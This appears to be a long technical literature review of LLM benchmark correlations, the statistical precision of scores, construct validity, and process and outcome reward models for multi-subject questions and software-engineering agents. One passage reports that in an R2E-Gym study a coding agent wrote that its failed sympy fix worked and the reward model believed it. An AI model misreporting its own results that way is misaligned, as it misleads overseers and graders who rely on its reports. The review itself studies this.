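Knowledge and reasoning benchmarks did not form separate groups. Desai and colleagues checked this by predicting models' answers to individual questions, giving each model either one ability score for a pair of benchmarks or a separate score for each. Their measure of accuracy runs from 0.5 for chance to 1 for perfect prediction. Separate scores raised accuracy by only 0.011 for a knowledge benchmark paired with a reasoning benchmark, and by 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks. The method can detect a real difference,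 since the gain was 0.062 when one benchmark tested whether models refuse harmful requests and the other tested whether they wrongly refuse harmless ones.

In a subset of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared scoring format predicted agreement better than a shared concept did. The effect of format was twice as large when the analysis distinguished three formats. When it separated only benchmarks scored by a language model from all others, the effect of concept disappeared.

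Desai and colleagues included only tasks that a model answers in a single turn, which excludes SWE-bench run in a scaffold. Their result still matters for comparisons with SWE-bench, because knowledge and repository benchmarks differ in format as well as subject. To separate the effects of format and subject, researchers would have to vary them independently, for example by setting multiple-choice questions about code and long research tasks about history. If coding is a distinct ability, scores on multiple-choice code questions should correlate more with SWE-bench scores than with scores on multiple-choice history questions.

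### Shared ability, shared growth or shared contamination

Correlated scores could mean that one underlying ability helps with many tasks, which Epoch AI calls the "deep" explanation. Its "contingent" explanation is that the skills are unrelated, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want models that do everything. Under either explanation, a new model should improve on most benchmarks together.

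Differences in model size and training could also produce the common factor. Ruan and colleagues found that, within a family of models, the main component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the computing power used for training. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between their general factor and a model's number of parameters (its adjustable values).

When Kearns removed the effect of parameter count from scores on the 19 reasoning tasks, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. In a model of the data that let size influence several abilities, two factors of similar strength replaced the dominant one, accounting for 41% and 36% of the shared variation. This supports the view that a single factor partly reflects size, but size explained only 47% of the original dominant factor, so that factor must also reflect something else.

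Controlling for release date has a smaller effect. Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysed how far each model was above or below it. The main factor's share fell from 90% to 77%, and all the correlations stayed positive. But this method doesn't account for differences in size between models of the same age, just as Kearns's doesn't account for differences in age and training data between models of the same size.

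Neither adjustment can rule out a shared ability. If larger models score higher because size gives them a general ability, removing the effect of size also removes part of that ability. A developer could learn more from an experiment that gives one copy of a model extra training on code and another copy the same amount of unrelated training, then tests both on law and chemistry. If the copy trained on code did better, the skills would be linked. If it improved only at coding, that would favour the contingent explanation.

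Contamination could produce a common factor if models that had seen the answers to one benchmark had usually seen the answers to others. This is plausible because some developers train more aggressively for tests than others. Private or newly written tests would help to check it. If contamination were the main cause, models' general scores on public benchmarks should predict their results on such tests poorly, and these tests should correlate less with each other than public ones do. Epoch AI suggests trying an uncontaminated test of something unusual, but notes that outsiders can't tell what is unusual for a model without seeing its training data.

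### How precise a score is

All of these comparisons use scores that contain random error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions. If a model gets a share p of n independent questions right, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). The measured score should be within about two standard errors of the model's score on the larger set 95% of the time.

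A score of 80% on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or 1.8 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of error of about 3.5 points either way. A score of 90% on the 14,042 test questions in the commonly used copy of MMLU has a standard error of only 0.25 points.

The formula underestimates the standard error when questions come in related groups. Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error on a reading test with many questions about each passage. Because many of Verified's tasks come from Django, 1.8 points probably understates the uncertainty about how a model would do on other projects.

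Comparing two models task by task on the same test can be much more precise than treating their scores as independent. If model A solves 400 of 500 tasks and model B solves 380, A leads by four points. Treating the scores as independent gives that difference a standard error of 2.6 points, so the lead could be chance. But if both models solve the same 375 tasks and fail the same 95, they differ on only 30, of which A solves 25 and B solves 5. Comparing them task by task lowers the standard error to 1.1 points, because tasks that are easy or hard for both models no longer add noise. The lead is then very unlikely to be chance.

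A model's answers also vary between attempts, so it helps to average several attempts at each task. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that researchers running controlled experiments can detect differences several times smaller if they make better use of paired results.

A standard error describes how much a score might change with another sample of the same kind of questions, marked the same way, so a small one doesn't make the score valid. Adding more questions with MMLU's rate of faults would narrow the error bar without correcting the score. On SWE-bench Verified, METR found a 24-point gap between test results and maintainers' decisions, which is far larger than any sampling error.

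### How often papers define what they measure

Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the ability it is said to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed how 445 papers introducing benchmarks dealt with it. A keyword search narrowed 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing to 2,189. GPT-4o mini then screened these down to 522 for human reviewers to check.

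Twenty-nine experts reviewed the remaining papers, answering a fixed list of questions about the ability each paper set out to measure, its tasks, its scoring and its conclusions. One expert read each paper, and a second sorted the answers into standard categories. For 46 papers, two experts did the full review independently. Their agreement was only 0.52 on a version of kappa, so the percentages are approximate, especially for questions that called for judgement.

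The reviewers found that 78.2% of the papers defined the ability they measured. They considered nearly half of those definitions contested, so only about 41% of all the papers had a widely accepted one. In 16.0% of the papers, the results came with uncertainty estimates or were compared using a statistical test. About half (53.4%) offered evidence that their benchmark was valid, and 35.2% compared it with other benchmarks of similar abilities.

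The review excludes benchmarks that companies release without publishing at a conference, so its percentages may not hold for tests such as FrontierCode. A clear definition is not enough to make a benchmark valid, but without one, a low correlation between two reasoning benchmarks is hard to interpret, because one test may be faulty or the two may be based on different ideas of reasoning.

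## Reward models trained on questions from many subjects

A benchmark can be useful for training even if researchers disagree about what its scores measure. Process reward models score each step of a solution, and researchers have trained most of them on mathematics problems. In *VersaPRM*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained one on all 14 subject areas of MMLU-Pro, and several later studies reused their data. These experiments are the main evidence on whether training on more subjects helps a reward model work on a wider range of problems.

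### Turning exam questions into labelled steps

Zeng and colleagues took up to 500 questions from each subject, 5,750 in all, and had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, answer each one 16 times with a chain of thought. They dropped solutions that were too long or had no readable answer, which left 84,098 of the 92,000.

A larger model from the same family, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, then looked for the first bad step in each solution. Its instructions defined a bad step as one that is wrong, hard to verify, off topic or a dead end, and included the correct answer from MMLU-Pro. If the model found no bad step, every step was labeled "right". Otherwise, the researchers labeled the steps before the bad one "right" and the bad one "wrong", and discarded everything after it. This produced 36,935 solutions with no bad step and 47,163 with one.

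The researchers checked 90 solutions by hand to see how reliable the labels were. They agreed with the labelling model on 83% of the 30 solutions it had passed and 70% of the 60 it had faulted. From this they estimate that about 75% of all the solutions are labelled correctly, though with such a small sample the true share could be between about 67% and 85%. They estimate that the labels in PRM800K, a set of mathematics solutions that people labelled for OpenAI, are about 80% accurate.

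The labelling model depended heavily on its instructions. When the researchers removed both the answer key and the definitions of good and bad steps, agreement on the passed solutions fell from 83% to 7%, because the model faulted nearly all of the sound ones. They removed the two together, so it's unclear how much each contributed. But the instructions tell the model to treat any contradiction of the key as an error, so a wrong key in MMLU-Pro can cause a sound step to be labelled "wrong".

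### How step scores choose an answer

To rank solutions, researchers combine the step scores, each between 0 and 1, into one score per solution. Zeng and colleagues tried the average, the last and the lowest step score. The lowest worked best, which makes sense if one bad step is enough to invalidate an argument.

*ContextPRM* (2025) trained another reward model on the same solutions with new labels. In an example from the paper, the question is which vitamin the body needs for beta-oxidation, the breakdown of fatty acids. The answer is riboflavin, but a four-step solution states in its second step that biotin is crucial and then picks biotin. The new model scores the steps 1.00, 0.01, 1.00 and 0.34, while VersaPRM scores them 1.00, 0.98, 1.00 and 1.00. The lowest step score becomes the solution's score, so the solution gets 0.01 from the new model and 0.98 from VersaPRM.

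Suppose a model writes N solutions with final answers a₁, ..., a_N and the reward model scores them s₁, ..., s_N. There are three common ways to choose an answer:

- Majority voting picks the answer that most solutions reach. It doesn't use the reward model.
- Weighted majority voting adds up the scores behind each answer, W(a) = Σ sᵢ over all solutions with aᵢ = a, and picks the answer with the largest total.
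- Best-of-N picks the answer of the single solution with the highest score.

For example, five solutions might give the answers A, A, A, B, B, with scores of 0.2, 0.3, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.8. Majority voting picks A by three to two. Weighted majority voting picks B, because the scores for A add up to 0.7 and those for B to 1.7. Best-of-N also picks B. If a sixth solution gave the answer C with a score of 0.95, best-of-N would pick C, while weighted voting would still pick B. Weighted voting is therefore less vulnerable to a single wrong solution with a very high score.

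### Gains over majority voting

Zeng and colleagues tested VersaPRM on 2,063 other MMLU-Pro questions, about 150 per subject. The table shows how many points weighted majority voting gained over plain majority voting with 16 solutions per question. The first two reward models in the table were trained only on mathematics. VersaPRM is the second of these, LlamaPRM800K, with further training on the MMLU-Pro solutions.

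| Subject | Majority voting | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | LlamaPRM800K | VersaPRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.40% | +4.80 | +3.00 | +6.47 |
| Chemistry | 58.67% | +2.00 | +1.80 | +7.46 |
| Law | 35.93% | +0.35 | +0.97 | +7.93 |
| Philosophy | 44.83% | +0.34 | +0.47 | +4.30 |
| Economics | 62.00% | +0.53 | +0.40 | +2.27 |
| History | 49.20% | +0.20 | +0.67 | +1.47 |
| All 14 subjects | 57.15% | +1.02 | +1.01 | +4.07 |

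The reward models trained on mathematics helped in mathematics and a little in chemistry, but hardly in law, philosophy or history. VersaPRM's lead over LlamaPRM800K is the fairest measure of what the new data added. That lead is about three points overall, seven in law and less than one in history.

The abstract of the published paper by Zeng and colleagues understates the contrast in law. It reports a gain of 1.3 points for the Qwen model, but the full results show a gain of 0.35 for Qwen and 1.3 for Math-Shepherd, another mathematics model.

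History's small gain amounts to about two questions out of 150. The amount of training data on a subject doesn't predict its gain well: computer science had only 110 training questions and gained 2.8 points, while economics had 500 and gained 2.3. A lack of data may still be one reason for history's small gain, since Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, count only 81 history questions in the training set.

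These gains may not hold with more than 16 solutions per question. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) trained an ordinary process reward model on the same data, using a smaller base model, and chose answers by best-of-N. When the number of solutions rose from 16 to 64, the model's accuracy fell from 60.7% to 57.1% in health and rose only from 48.0% to 48.7% in history. Adding solutions also makes the reward model more likely to overrate a wrong one.

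Some of VersaPRM's mistakes come from superficial features of the text. *CoLD* (2025) corrects the scores of process reward models for length bias. Applying this correction to VersaPRM raised accuracy in several subjects, including economics, biology and philosophy.

### Mathematics only against a mix of subjects, at equal size

VersaPRM's lead over LlamaPRM800K doesn't prove that training on a variety of subjects helps. VersaPRM was also trained on 84,098 more solutions, all written for MMLU-Pro questions by the same small model that wrote the test solutions, so it could have improved just by adapting to the format.

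To test whether the format or amount of the new data explained VersaPRM's gains, Zeng and colleagues trained two more reward models, both starting from LlamaPRM800K. They trained one only on the mathematics part of the data, which has 500 questions and 6,940 solutions, and the other on a random subset of the same size from all the subjects. If so, the two models should do equally well.

The model trained on the mixed data did better under weighted majority voting, both in mathematics and in the other subjects. The researchers showed this in a graph without stating the size of the gap, though they describe the advantage in mathematics as slight.

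This is the most direct test of subject variety in these studies. It rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that the model only learned MMLU-Pro's format, because the model would have learned that format just as well from the mathematics questions.

The advantage in mathematics is the most surprising result. Mathematics makes up 8% of the full data, so a random subset of this size should contain only about 570 mathematics solutions, a twelfth of what the other model received. Zeng and colleagues suggest that training on other subjects may also improve performance in mathematics. But LlamaPRM800K had already trained on tens of thousands of mathematics solutions, so another 6,940 may have added little. The slight difference on 150 questions could also be due to chance.

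The choice of starting model also makes the result in the other subjects harder to interpret, because one model was trained further on a familiar subject while the other was trained on mostly new material. To tell whether variety or novelty explains the result, researchers would need to compare the mixed set with an equally large set from a single new subject, such as law.

Like VersaPRM, *ContextPRM* started from LlamaPRM800K, and it trained a separate model on each subject. On average, the psychology model gained 3.6 points over majority voting, the philosophy model 3.4, the health model 2.9, the physics model 1.7 and the history model 1.2. *ContextPRM* reports that VersaPRM, which was trained on all the subjects together, gained 2.7 points, less than the psychology, philosophy and health models.

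That result may not be evidence against variety, because *ContextPRM* also changed the labels and the training method. Its models learn to judge whether each step follows sensibly, given only the question and the previous step. Trained this way on the full data, its model gained 5.4 points across all subjects, more than any single-subject model. But the full data has 11 times as many solutions as the psychology set and 27 times as many as the philosophy set, so the extra gain could come from either variety or size.

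*ContextPRM* explains the differences between subjects by arguing that philosophy and psychology teach general logic, while history and physics mostly teach facts. The evidence for this is thin, because history had only 1,275 training solutions and physics is close to the mathematics the starting model could already do. The biotin example doesn't fit the explanation well either, because spotting that error takes knowledge of biochemistry.

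Another limitation is that the mixed set included every subject in the test. The model trained on it may have done better in law because its training data included some law, not because training on varied subjects improved its judgment in unfamiliar ones. The difference matters a lot if a reward model has to work in a field it wasn't trained on, but hardly at all if its developer can collect questions in every subject of interest. A stricter test would train the model on 13 subjects and test it on the fourteenth, with the amount of training data held constant.

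### Scoring steps or whole solutions

Step labels are expensive, and Lee and colleagues tested whether they are worth having by comparing four types of reward model, all built on the same 14-billion-parameter base model and trained on the MMLU-Pro solutions. Two, an outcome classifier and a process classifier, return only numbers. The process classifier scores a solution by its lowest step score, as VersaPRM does.

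The other two types write out a check before giving a verdict. One reviews the whole solution and ends with "Yes" or "No". The other gives a verdict on each step and is trained to stop at the first error. For both, the score is the probability the model assigns to a final "Yes", averaged over ten separate checks. A larger reasoning model wrote the example checks for training, and the researchers kept only those whose verdicts matched the known labels.

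Five models then wrote 16 solutions to each test question, and each reward model picked one. The table shows how often the chosen answer was right.

| Model that wrote the solutions | Majority voting | Outcome classifier | Process classifier | Written check of the whole solution | Written check of each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 48.4% | 61.1% | 60.3% | 65.3% | 59.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.5% | 68.0% | 68.0% | 70.1% | 67.4% |
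| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.5% | 64.9% | 64.9% | 70.0% | 64.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 55.0% | 61.9% | 61.3% | 64.6% | 62.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 72.0% | 72.2% | 72.6% | 76.0% | 73.8% |

The written check of the whole solution ranked first every time and beat majority voting by ten points on average. The other three types beat it by an average of 6.3 to 6.5 points. The written check of each step beat both classifiers on the solutions by Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-70B, although Lee and colleagues describe it as uncompetitive.

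The two classifiers performed almost identically, so the step labels added no measurable benefit beyond the answer key. But in mathematics, where the researchers used the human labels in PRM800K, the process classifier did better than the outcome classifier.

Label quality may explain the difference. Llama-3.1-8B gets about half of the questions right on a single try, so lucky guesses among ten options should make up only about 6% of its solutions, far below the roughly 25% of solutions whose step labels are wrong.

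Some of the gains probably come from the reward model's own knowledge. A reasoning model with 14 billion parameters can often work out the answer itself, which helps most when a weaker model wrote the solutions. The written check of the whole solution added 17 points for SmolLM3-3B but only four for Llama-3.1-70B, and the classifiers barely improved on majority voting for the 70B model. Zeng and colleagues found that VersaPRM slightly improved the law answers of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model. Neither result is much evidence of how much such reward models would help today's leading models.

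Written checks are also expensive. Checking a whole solution took 0.057 seconds, against 0.0005 for a classifier, or over 100 times as long.

Lee and colleagues also trained each type of reward model on one subject at a time and tested it on that subject. Both classifiers did much worse than versions trained on all 14 subjects, and the outcome classifier's performance fell slightly more. The two types that write out their checks did only a little worse, and in some cases improved. The researchers think writing a check lets the model use what it has already learned, so it needs fewer examples.

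The classifier results show that data from other subjects can help. A classifier trained on law alone did worse in law than one trained on law and 13 other subjects, so some of what the second classifier learned from those subjects must have carried over. The results don't show that variety is better than more data on the same subject, because each single-subject set had, on average, a fourteenth of the full data. A classifier trained on 84,098 law solutions, as many as in the full set, might have done better than the one trained on all 14 subjects.

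### Long solutions and noisy labels

When a process reward model judges a solution by its lowest step score, wrongly rejecting one step is enough to reject a correct solution, so long solutions are more likely to be rejected by mistake. If the model passes each sound step 95% of the time, independently of the others, it will pass every step of a sound five-step solution 77% of the time, but only 36% of the time for a sound 20-step solution.

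Lee and colleagues give a mathematical version of this argument. They multiply the step scores and measure the squared error in the logarithm of the product. They assume that the errors have an average variance of at least σ² per step, that each error is correlated only with those up to k steps away, and that the covariance between two errors is never below −ρ. The expected squared error for a solution with T steps is then at least (σ² − 2kρ)T. This lower bound grows in proportion to T if σ² is greater than 2kρ. For whole-solution scoring, they prove an upper bound on the error that doesn't depend on length.

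The contrast between the two comes partly from an assumption in the proof for whole-solution scoring that the variance of the scoring error stays bounded however long the solution is. This may not hold, because a long argument could also be harder to judge as a whole.

The experimental evidence is mixed. Both types of step scoring lost more accuracy on longer solutions than the whole-solution types did. But across the 14 subjects, the correlation between average solution length and the gain over majority voting was −0.61 for the written check of each step and −0.06 for the process classifier. With 14 subjects, −0.06 is indistinguishable from zero.

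Long solutions also give a model more chances to correct its own mistakes. A reward model trained only on solutions cut off at the first error has no examples of these corrections, so it tends to reject solutions that contain them. In ProcessBench, a set of mathematics solutions with human step labels, 15.3% of the solutions contain a wrong step but reach the correct answer. Lee and colleagues found that step scoring did particularly badly on these solutions, and did worse with a larger base model.

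Some of these solutions, though, may reach the right answer by luck after a mistake rather than by correcting it. A reward model is right to reject them, but the comparison counts the rejection as an error because the final answer is correct.

The whole-solution types rely on the reasoning steps rather than simply remembering the answers. Their accuracy dropped sharply when the researchers replaced the intermediate steps with steps from other solutions and left the final step unchanged.

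Wrong labels are the other suspected cause. Lee and colleagues deliberately flipped some of PRM800K's step labels and found that the process classifier was very sensitive to these errors, while the written check of each step was robust to them. On MMLU-Pro, the written check of each step had a different problem, because the model trained mostly on short solutions and then had to judge long ones. The filter kept a training example only if its verdict on every step up to the first error matched the labels, which is much less likely for a long solution. If each verdict has a 90% chance of matching, a three-step solution passes 73% of the time and a ten-step one 35%. The filter kept only 28% of the examples (13.5% in engineering), against 51% for the whole-solution version.

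Attempts to fix these problems have brought only small gains. Loosening the filter improved the written check of each step from 64.3% to 64.8%, still five points behind the whole-solution version. Relabelling the steps with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash improved the process classifier by one point. *ContextPRM* used GPT-4o mini to relabel all 84,098 solutions. GPT-4o mini found an earlier first error in 43% of them, including a quarter of the solutions previously labelled "correct", where it now found an error. Yet with ordinary training, the new labels raised accuracy by only 0.84 points in the subjects furthest from mathematics.

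So either the new labels are about as noisy as the old ones or noise isn't the main obstacle. The first is plausible because people did none of the relabelling. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), an overview of the field, notes that automatically generated step labels can be worse than human ones, and that filtering for agreement can make them more reliable. But the MMLU-Pro experiments show that such filtering can distort the training data by removing long solutions.

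### Learning step scores without step labels

If step labels are costly and unreliable, a reward model might learn to find the faulty step from whole-solution labels alone. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, start from the principle that a solution is right only if every step is right. The reward model estimates the probability p_t that the solution contains an error by step t, and a formula combines these estimates into one prediction for the whole solution. Training compares only this prediction with the solution's label.

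The most obvious formula takes the highest of the estimates. When Jia and colleagues tried it, the model soon gave almost every step a probability near zero and attributed the error to the last step. That step contains the final answer, so the model could predict the label from it alone without learning where the error was.

Their solution is a weighted average, Σ w_t p_t, in which each weight w_t is proportional to e^(p_t/α). Every step counts, but steps that look more suspicious count for more. For three steps with estimates of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, setting α to 0.2 gives a combined value of 0.87. The result approaches the maximum, 0.9, as α gets very small, and the plain average, 0.37, as α gets very large.

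In mathematics, this method beat earlier methods that also do not use human step labels. Its average F1 score for finding the first error was 40.2, compared with 38.1 for the next best method with the same base model. F1 here combines how often the model finds the first error in a faulty solution with how often it accepts a correct one.

Jia and colleagues also tried the method on the MMLU-Pro solutions, where it scored 46.0, against 49.5 for a model trained on every step label. They derived each whole-solution label from the step labels, so the 70B model still had to inspect every solution. Using the answer key instead would have tested whether the method works with labels that take less work to produce. They also split the 84,098 solutions at random, and with about 15 solutions per question, nearly every test question must also have appeared in training.

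The F1 score combines a model's results on faulty and sound solutions, and the bigger problem is with the sound ones. The model trained on every step label found the first error in 77% of the faulty solutions but passed only 36% of the sound ones. The model trained without step labels passed 33%. Both models therefore rejected about two thirds of the solutions labelled as sound, although some of those labels are wrong. Such a reward model can still rank solutions usefully if wrong ones tend to score even lower, but its judgements of individual solutions are unreliable.

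Labeling solutions with an answer key would mark lucky guesses as right, violating the assumption that a right answer means sound steps. Jia and colleagues simulated this in mathematics by replacing up to 20% of the sound solutions with flawed ones that were still labeled "right". F1 fell only from 64.3 to 62.0, so lucky guesses at the rate expected on MMLU-Pro might do little harm.

### Training and test questions from the same benchmark

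Zeng and colleagues kept their test and training questions separate, but both sets came from MMLU-Pro and may share the same quirks. For example, a reward model could learn to recognize MMLU-Pro's machine-written wrong options, which would raise its score on this benchmark without making it better at judging reasoning.

The equal-size comparison only partly guards against this. The options in mathematics questions are often numbers, so a model trained only on mathematics would have little chance to learn what a machine-written wrong option looks like in law, while a model trained on the mixed set could learn it.

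Tests on other benchmarks provide better evidence. Lee and colleagues tested their reward models, trained on MMLU-Pro, on GPQA Diamond, MedQA (medical exam questions) and LEXam (law exam questions), with 16 solutions per question. The written check of the whole solution did best on GPQA Diamond. On MedQA and LEXam, both types of written check clearly beat both classifiers, but the researchers could use solutions from only two small models because the other models did worse than random guessing.

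So the advantage of written checks isn't due only to peculiarities of MMLU-Pro. Training on MMLU-Pro may not have created that advantage, since the base model might already have known enough medicine and law to check the answers. Testing the same base model without this training would show how much the training added. The classifiers may have done worse because they relied on features specific to MMLU-Pro, or because they needed more medical and legal examples than it contains.

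All three outside tests cover subjects that are also in the training data, and like MMLU-Pro they consist of exam questions. Zeng and colleagues suggest harder, open-ended problems as a better test of whether a reward model generalises.

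## Reward models trained on software tasks

Reward models for code are useful because the tests that would label a patch right or wrong are often missing or hard to run. When a user asks an agent to fix a new bug, there are no tests yet that fail before the fix and pass after it, so if the agent writes eight patches, a reward model can help choose among them. Old bugs come with tests, but running them requires a working copy of the project with the right supporting software. For *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) extracted 64,689 tasks from 358 Python repositories but built working environments for only 2,438 of them, from 11 repositories. The environments took about 200 hours of manual work to build and fill six terabytes.

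Tests also give little information. If sixteen attempts at a task all fail, they all score zero, even if changing one line would make one of them work. Reinforcement learning for coding agents usually learns from differences between attempts at the same task, so it learns nothing from these sixteen. A reward model can give each one a different score between 0 and 1. It might also make up for some of the tests' mistakes, which are common. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* reports that 55% of the SWE-Gym tasks judged by two AI models have a test that rejects correct fixes.

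Learned scores have their own weaknesses. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) notes that scoring a patch without running it takes few resources but is less reliable, and that the score can depend on style rather than whether the code works. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) concludes that running the code gives the most dependable reward and that other signals work best alongside it.

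### From an agent's work to a probability

A coding agent leaves a long record of each attempt, with the issue, every command and its output, the agent's own comments and the final patch. Pan and colleagues trained a model to read this record and answer YES or NO to whether the agent had solved the issue. The score comes from the probabilities that the model assigns to the two words. If l_y and l_n are their logarithms, the score is

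r = e^(l_y) / (e^(l_y) + e^(l_n)).

For example, if the model gives YES a probability of 60% and NO 20%, with the rest spread over other words, the score is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75.

Pan and colleagues trained a reward model on 2,636 records of agents' attempts and used SWE-Gym's tests to label them. Half were successes, 443 from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 875 from their own agent, a fine-tuned Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. That agent solved 20.6% of SWE-bench Verified with one attempt per task. When it made 16 attempts per task and the reward model picked one, it solved 32.0%. At least one of the 16 attempts passed on 42.8% of the tasks, so the reward model achieved about half of the possible gain.

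In Pan and colleagues' experiments, mixing records from different models seemed to help. With eight attempts per task, a reward model trained on the mixture reached about 27%, while one trained only on records from GPT-4o and Claude levelled off at around 22%. But the GPT-4o and Claude records included only a third as many successes as the mixture, so the amount of data may explain part of the difference.

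They also tested whether their agent, rather than the reward model, needed more varied repositories. They trained it on a quarter, half and all of the data, adding either random attempts or one whole repository after another. Performance rose about equally fast either way, and they concluded that repository diversity was not yet a bottleneck. But the data covered only 11 repositories, so the experiment couldn't show what hundreds would add.

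*R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh et al., 2025) makes tasks easier to produce by starting from ordinary code changes. A language model writes the missing issue and, if necessary, the missing tests. This produced 8,135 tasks. Agents trained on 400 attempts did about equally well whether the issues were synthetic (27.8%) or real (28.0%).

One study compared two ways to choose among a coding agent's attempts at an issue: a reward model and a second agent that writes new tests for the issue. The coding agent solved 34.4% of SWE-bench Verified in one attempt, and at least one of 26 attempts succeeded on 64.4% of the tasks. The attempts chosen by the reward model solved 42.8% of the tasks, and those chosen by the test-writing agent solved 43.7%. Combining the two methods raised this to 51.0%.

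Combining generated tests with a reward model works because the two methods fail in different ways. For most tasks, fewer than 20% of the generated tests distinguished the top correct patches from the incorrect ones, which left many ties, while the reward model rarely produces ties. Jain and colleagues keep only the attempts with the highest reward-model scores, then add each attempt's score to the number of tests it passes. Because the score is between 0 and 1 and the number of tests is a whole number, the score only breaks ties.

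Jain and colleagues suspected that their reward model relied too much on the agent's comments. In one failed attempt at a sympy task, the agent had written that its fix worked, and the reward model gave such remarks too much weight and scored the attempt as a success. When the model was given only the final patch, the attempts it selected solved 37.6% of the tasks, compared with 42.8% with the full record. But removing just the comments lowered the rate only to 41.4%. Most of the drop therefore probably came from losing other parts of the record, such as command output, which is legitimate evidence.

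### Equal selection, unequal training

Researchers had mostly judged these reward models by their best-of-N gains. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) found that these gains are not enough to judge a reward model that will also guide reinforcement learning. They compared two reward models that raised the resolve rate by similar amounts, 4.7 points for A and 4.5 for B. The agent improved steadily when A's scores were the reward, but training with B's scores became unstable and eventually collapsed.

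Best-of-N depends only on which attempt gets the highest score. In reinforcement learning, every score matters, because training makes high-scoring attempts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The table shows how two invented reward models, X and Y, might score five attempts at one task.

| Attempt | Result | Score from X | Score from Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Solved | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | Solved | 0.7 | 0.3 |
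| 3 | Failed | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 4 | Failed | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 5 | Failed | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Both pick attempt 1, so they are equally good at selection. But Y would also teach the agent to imitate attempts 3 and 4.

AUC (area under the curve) measures this difference. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance level. The table has two successes and three failures, which make six success-failure pairs. X orders all six correctly, for an AUC of 1. Y orders four correctly, for an AUC of 0.67.

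Calibration error measures how far the scores are from actual success rates. Shum and colleagues sort the attempts into ten bins by score. In each bin they take the gap between the average score and the share of successes, then average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of attempts. If a reward model gives 100 attempts a score of 0.9 and 60 succeed, and gives another 100 a score of 0.2 and 20 succeed, the gaps are 0.3 and 0, so the calibration error is 0.15.

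A reward model can do well on AUC and badly on calibration, or the reverse. Halving all of X's scores would leave its AUC at 1 but make those for the successful attempts far too low. Assigning every attempt the average success rate as its score would produce perfect calibration but an AUC of 0.5.

Model A's AUC was 0.095 higher than Model B's, and its calibration error was about a third of B's. These differences could well explain the collapse, but the models' training data also differed, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered. Both models were trained on 20,000 records. A's records had two successes for every failure and came from several agents and task collections, while B's had four failures for every success and came only from Claude's attempts at SWE-rebench tasks.

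The theoretical case for calibration is also weaker than Shum and colleagues suggest. They argue that a perfectly calibrated score gives the same average training update as the true result. But a reward model that gave every attempt the average success rate would be perfectly calibrated, and the agent would learn nothing from it. Their training method also subtracts each task's average reward and divides by the standard deviation, so if the score were the only reward, halving every score would ruin calibration without changing the training. Calibration matters more when the errors are uneven, or when the score is added to another reward.

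Their AUC is also limited because it pools attempts at all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. A reward model could get a fairly high AUC just by giving higher scores to attempts at easy tasks, but for reinforcement learning it must distinguish between attempts at the same task.

### What the training data should contain

Shum and colleagues then varied the training data. They trained each reward model from the same 30-billion-parameter Qwen model and tested it on attempts at the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Two agents, Qwen3-Coder-Flash and the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Max, each made 32 attempts at every task.

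Reward models trained on more than 20,000 records generally selected better patches as the number of attempts to choose from grew. Some trained on fewer than 5,000 selected worse ones, because each extra attempt is another chance for a wrong patch to get an extreme score. Increasing the training data from 25,000 to 100,000 records barely improved selection but made the scores more reliable. Calibration error fell from 0.481 with 500 records to about a seventh of that with 100,000.

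With the total number of successes and failures held constant, two successes per failure gave the highest AUC and the lowest calibration error for both agents. The ratio had little effect on selection. For Flash, the rate was 62.0% at two successes to one failure and 60.2% at one to eight, a gap of nine tasks. For Max, one to four did slightly better than two to one.

Much of the effect on calibration probably comes from the success rate the reward model learns from its training data. With one success for every eight failures, only 11% of the training records are successes, but Max solves 67% of the tasks in a single attempt. The gap is 0.56, close to the measured calibration error of 0.541. A developer could correct much of such an error by rescaling the scores after training.

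A reward model can't score a record longer than its context window. The reward models from SWE-Gym and R2E-Gym could read about 32,000 tokens. At that limit, Shum and colleagues' model could score only 12.5% of the records, and its picks solved 67.4% of the tasks, barely more than a single attempt by Max. At 128,000 tokens, it could score 99.5% of the records, and its picks solved 73.0% of the tasks. Doubling the limit to 256,000 tokens added 1.4 points, but only 0.5% of the records were left to score, so part of that gain may be noise.

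This limit probably also explains an odd result for the SWE-Gym reward model. Its AUC on Flash's attempts was 0.776, almost as high as the finished SWE-RM's 0.783, but the attempts it picked solved 51.2% of the tasks, no better than a single attempt. The attempts SWE-RM picked solved 62.0%.

Shum and colleagues compared reward models trained on an agent's own attempts, on Claude Sonnet 4's attempts, and on a mixture of the two. The mixture gave the highest AUC for both agents, Flash and Max. For Flash, the AUC was 0.804 with the mixture, 0.785 with its own attempts, and 0.778 with Claude's. In selection, the mixture did best for Flash, at 59.6%, but worst for Max, at 70.2% compared with 71.0% for training on Max's own attempts.

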